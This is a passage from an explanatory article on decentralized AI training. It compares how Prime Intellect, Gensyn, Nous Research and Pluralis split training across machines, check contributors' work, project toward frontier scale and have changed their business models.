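Reinforcement learning avoids much of the bandwidth problem. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to each question. A program scores them, for example by checking a sum or running code, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, and the machines that do it don't need to communicate with each other. They download the weights now and then and send back text. They also need less memory than a training machine because they store no gradients or optimizer averages.

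Prime Intellect used this division of labour to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. At each step, contributors' machines generated 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 mathematics and coding problems. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the answers would total only around 160 megabytes of text. A central cluster used them to update the weights, then sent out the new version through relay servers.

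The weights were 62 gigabytes, and sending them to every machine took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked answers had come back. The cluster needed 21 minutes for its own part of a step. Contributors worked with weights at least two steps old so that everyone stayed busy during these delays. In a test on a 1.5-billion-weight model, Prime Intellect found that using answers produced with weights up to four steps old did not harm learning.

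Strangers could join if their machines passed automatic checks, but they could only generate answers. Prime Intellect controlled the training cluster, the relay servers and the software that assigned the work, and it checked the answers before using them. About four-fifths of the computing went into generating answers, so outsiders could supply most of it without touching the master copy of the weights. A single gaming card was still too small, since the model alone would fill three 24-gigabyte cards.

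INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and the two scored about the same on the 2025 edition. It gained 1.7 points on a coding benchmark and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Prime Intellect also tried to teach it to think for a requested number of tokens, but the two-week experiment was too short for that to work. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement, so INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the training system works than that it produces a stronger model. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

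In Gensyn's RL Swarm, each participant trains their own model, and the machines exchange only rollouts, which are the models' attempts at answering questions. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called SAPO. Each machine publishes some of its questions as plain text, along with the correct solutions and its own attempts. Other machines pick from this pool, mix the borrowed attempts with their own, score them and learn from them as if they had written them all. Because the machines share only text, the models can differ in size and design, and a laptop can take part.

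In the main experiment, eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion weights practised logic and arithmetic puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Each learned from eight sets of answers per round:

| Own sets | Borrowed sets | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

The best mixture received 94% more total reward over the whole of training than training alone, which doesn't mean that the finished models were 94% better. The comparison also favoured sharing, because the machines discarded sets with nothing to learn from, such as those in which every attempt was wrong, before borrowing, while the models training alone had to use everything they produced. Some of the gain may come from this filtering. With six borrowed sets out of eight, the models repeatedly learned and then forgot, which Amico and colleagues attribute partly to good models copying worse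 ones.

They also ran an open demonstration, in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own hardware and a Gensyn server tested them. The same 0.5-billion-weight model did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds. Qwen3 0.6B, a stronger model of about the same size, gained nothing. The volunteers' software didn't filter out useless answers, and Amico and colleagues think better selection might help stronger models too.

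RL Swarm was easier for strangers to join than any of the Prime Intellect or Nous Research runs, but it left them with thousands of separate small models, which the method does not combine into a larger one.

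## Where the four disagree, and where they work together

### Does every site need the whole model?

Pluralis argues that if every site must hold a whole copy of the model, the model can be no larger than the smallest site can hold. The usual reply is that a site can be a cluster, which can hold as much as its owner can pay for. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are similar in size, but a contributor to INTELLECT-1 needed a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a contributor to Pluralis-8B needed one GPU with 24 gigabytes.

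Larger models would widen that difference. Weights, gradient and AdamW's two averages take 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes before activations. Every site would have to own at least 25 of those servers, which rules out almost anyone who doesn't already run a small data centre. According to Avraham and colleagues, Pluralis's software keeps AdamW's averages in the computer's main memory, which leaves about 8 bytes per weight on the GPU. A 24-gigabyte card could hold at most 3 billion weights. Home GPUs could take part, but the model would need more than 330 stages, and every passage of text would cross more than 50 times as many boundaries between stages as in Pluralis-8B.

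So using whole copies doesn't put a fixed cap on model size, but it does limit who can contribute. Pluralis hasn't yet shown that splitting a model makes it possible to train one too large for whole copies. Even Pluralis-13B, at about 208 gigabytes, would have fitted on a single INTELLECT-1 server. Consilience 40B, the largest model any of the four has tried to pretrain over the internet, used whole copies. Covenant AI, which isn't one of the four, has since trained a model with 72 billion weights the same way. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model too big for any one contributor to hold and compare it with a whole-copy model that used the same amount of computing.

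The two camps overlap in practice. Gensyn describes its SkipPipe method as a way to schedule pipelines. It lets parts of a batch skip some stages, and chooses their routes to save time and work around failures with as little harm to learning as possible. Prime Intellect used a pipeline to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, and Pluralis averages the replicas within each stage.

### Should the weights be public?

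Prime Intellect and Nous Research publish their weights. Prime Intellect released *INTELLECT-3* with its weights, training software, data and evaluations. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, retrain it, and keep using it if the company closes. Contributors to an open model can use it like anyone else, but have no claim on what other people earn from it. Two cloud companies, Parasail and Nebius, served INTELLECT-3 from its release.

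Prime Intellect originally planned to give contributors a share in its models, but it is hard to see what a share in a freely copied model would pay. Long's plan solves that problem by withholding the weights, but users then have to pay the network's price and rely on it to keep running. Without the weights, they also can't run the model offline or change it unless the network cooperates, so Long goes too far in thinking that this one compromise preserves every benefit of open source.

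His competitors provide some of the best evidence for his other argument, that open AI depends on large companies giving models away. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on a model from Alibaba and INTELLECT-3 on one from Z.ai, and Nous Research built Hermes 4.3 on one from ByteDance. If those companies stopped publishing weights, both labs would have to pretrain their own base models or find other suppliers.

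The economic half of Long's argument is still untested. None of the four has reported a model whose users pay the people who trained it. To work, such a model would need customers who prefer it to a free one, and enough income to cover the contributors' electricity and hardware costs.

### How can strangers' work be checked?

Once a network pays strangers, some will be tempted to send back made-up results. Gensyn argues in its announcement of *Verde* that a trusted intermediary can't solve this for a large market, because it would have to repeat every task or approve every supplier by hand.

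Gensyn's alternative, set out in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), gives the same job to two or more suppliers. Each one records a hash, a short fingerprint, of the model's state after every training step. If the final hashes match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee compares the hashes from the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats the process within that half until it finds the step where the suppliers diverged. For 60,000 steps, this takes at most 16 comparisons.

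The referee then searches the calculations within that step for the first operation where the suppliers had the same inputs but different outputs. It recomputes only that operation, which might be a single matrix multiplication, to determine which supplier was wrong.

At least two suppliers must each do the entire job, and at least one must be honest. Arun and colleagues warn that suppliers might collude or rent machines in the same faulty data centre. Honest suppliers also need payment for the time they spend on disputes. The researchers would like a blockchain program to act as referee, but Ethereum's software has no built-in support for the fractional numbers that models use.

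Verde also requires honest suppliers to get the same answer down to the last bit. Normally they don't, because computers round after each addition and different chips add in different orders. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

Gensyn's RepOps library makes every chip add in the same order and round at the same points. It also replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero, because Apple's GPUs already do this. It computes each random number from only a seed and a position, so the numbers stay the same however the machines divide the work.

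In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. A volunteer can replay a step on a home computer, one GPU's share at a time, and compare the result with the published hash. This can reveal training on undisclosed data, such as examples that plant a backdoor, but it can't show whether the disclosed data was good.

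The training ran on 48 H100s in one Google Cloud cluster, so OPEN-1B is an example of decentralized checking rather than decentralized training. Training took 27.8 days, so a full audit, which repeats all 80,957 steps, would occupy a single H100 for about three and a half years. Many volunteers would have to share the work, and they would all depend on RepOps, which is proprietary.

Donaghy and colleagues report that exact reproducibility made training about five times slower, but that comparison leaves out the time spent calculating hashes. With hashing on, as in the real run, the cluster processed 169,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.14 million for ordinary software, so it was nearly seven times slower. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

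OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter training, but the 8-bit arithmetic probably lowered the score too. They also trained the same design on the same data with ordinary 16-bit software, and OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that model's, so its perplexity was around 22% higher. Gensyn is now training a larger auditable model, open-8b, which it intends for practical use.

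Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checks rollouts, which is an easier problem. Each worker sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations along with its answer. The checker runs the finished answer through the model and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. This takes much less compute than the original work because the model can process a finished answer in one pass but needs one pass per token to write it. TOPLOC can catch a worker who secretly used a smaller model, but it doesn't check gradients.

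On Psyche, the coordinator randomly picks some participants as witnesses to report which training updates arrived in time. Their reports let the run continue without a central server, but an update that arrives on time can still be wrong.

Pluralis checks the software package before a machine joins. Each machine also monitors itself and quits if, for example, its gradients contain invalid values. This should catch broken hardware, but the monitor runs on the contributor's computer, so it offers little protection against an owner who gets altered software past the first check.

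Gensyn's method gives the strongest guarantee, but its overhead is too high for most training runs. TOPLOC looks like the best tradeoff for now, provided outsiders only generate answers. For outsiders who calculate gradients, a convincing test would be an open run in which some participants were paid to cheat. None of the four has reported such a run.

### Can this reach the frontier?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and the largest centralized ones 5-fold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

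Epoch AI doubted that they would hold, mainly because the projects would struggle to find enough machines. At Folding@home's peak speed, 100 days of training would amount to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and concluded that they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

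Spreading training across many sites also takes more computing. Epoch AI extrapolated from published DiLoCo results that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

The four have since fallen well behind the trend. Another year of 20-fold growth would have led to a training run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. Pluralis-8B used 3.08 × 10²² operations, about half as many as INTELLECT-1 used in 2024.

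The gap matters for regulation because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the most capable models need huge data centres, which governments can find. Epoch AI warned that decentralized projects limit the model sizes that such rules can reach. A rule might apply to training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. The biggest active network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, could in principle complete one in about three and a half years, and a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need 16 months. The models might be out of date by the end, but inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss these runs.

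### Four different businesses

Prime Intellect has moved furthest from the original idea. INTELLECT-3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 106 billion weights for each token. The company spent two months training it, starting from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs with fast internal connections. Prime Intellect kept the asynchronous reinforcement learning that slow links had made necessary for INTELLECT-2, because the method also stops a cluster from waiting for the slowest answers.

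The company now sells that training system to other businesses. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. One customer, the finance company Ramp, trained a model to search spreadsheets and found it more accurate than leading closed models. Axios (2026) reported that the round valued Prime Intellect at $1 billion. The company plans larger clusters and larger reinforcement learning runs, and its announcement doesn't mention training across the internet.

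Prime Intellect's newest product is Prime Agent, a coding agent launched in August 2026. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, report more than 300,000 downloads. Over two weeks, they had more than 2,000 copies of the agent work together to rewrite its own code.

Gensyn has turned towards betting. In April 2026 it launched Delphi, where people create markets on future events and an AI model decides who won. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), the creator of a market chooses the model in advance and earns 1.5% of the trading volume. Gensyn takes another 0.5% to spend on its own cryptocurrency token. Delphi uses the company's work on reproducible computing, which lets anyone rerun the model and check the verdict.

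Fielding told The Block that such markets would eventually drive the training of models on decentralized hardware. Gensyn currently says on its *RL Swarm* page that no official swarms are running, and suggests that visitors try Delphi. People can still join swarms that other users run.

Nous Research described its change of direction as a move "from provability to performance". It has rebuilt Psyche's software to handle different kinds of models, and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and plans to add reinforcement learning. Its commercial effort has gone into the Hermes agent, which doesn't need Psyche to attract customers.

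Pluralis is the only one of the four still built mainly around public training runs, but it has also begun working with other companies' models. It reports that its new method for adapting existing open-weight models learns as well as uncompressed training, with more than 40 times the throughput on links of about 200 megabits per second. Adapting a good model could be useful sooner than pretraining one from scratch, because it takes far less computing. But it fits awkwardly with Long's plan, because anyone can download the original model for free and the network could charge only for what its own training added.

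### Shared backers, borrowed methods and criticism

Despite their disagreements, some of the four share investors. CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm, co-led Prime Intellect's $5.5 million seed round in 2024 and Pluralis's $7.6 million round in 2025, and The Block also names it among Gensyn's investors. Fielding and Mitra have also personally invested in Prime Intellect. Sharing a backer doesn't mean the companies work together, and an investor unsure which approach will win has good reason to fund several.

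They also draw on the same research. INTELLECT-1 and Gensyn's NoLoCo built on Google DeepMind's DiLoCo. Pluralis has published its own variation, which, like NoLoCo, replaces exact agreement between sites with approximate mixing. In tests on models with about a billion weights, Pluralis's version kept pace with DiLoCo's learning, spent less time waiting and coped better with failures. The companies didn't need an agreement with each other for any of this, because the methods are public.

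In July 2026 Pluralis and Namhoon Lee of POSTECH, a South Korean university, organised a workshop in Seoul during ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Pluralis Research's *ICML Workshop* describes talks and posters by university and industry researchers on training split models over slow links. None of the other three co-organised the workshop.

Their public criticism is mostly about methods. Long complained in 2025 that every existing decentralized project copied the whole model to each participant. Gensyn's objection to approving suppliers by hand applies to INTELLECT-1's private network, and its doubts about trusted intermediaries apply to the service that admits machines to Pluralis's runs. Donaghy and colleagues argue that publishing weights, data and a recipe isn't enough if nobody can prove that the recipe produced the model. That criticism applies to Prime Intellect and Nous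 Research as much as to larger labs.

No joint training run between any of the four has come to light.
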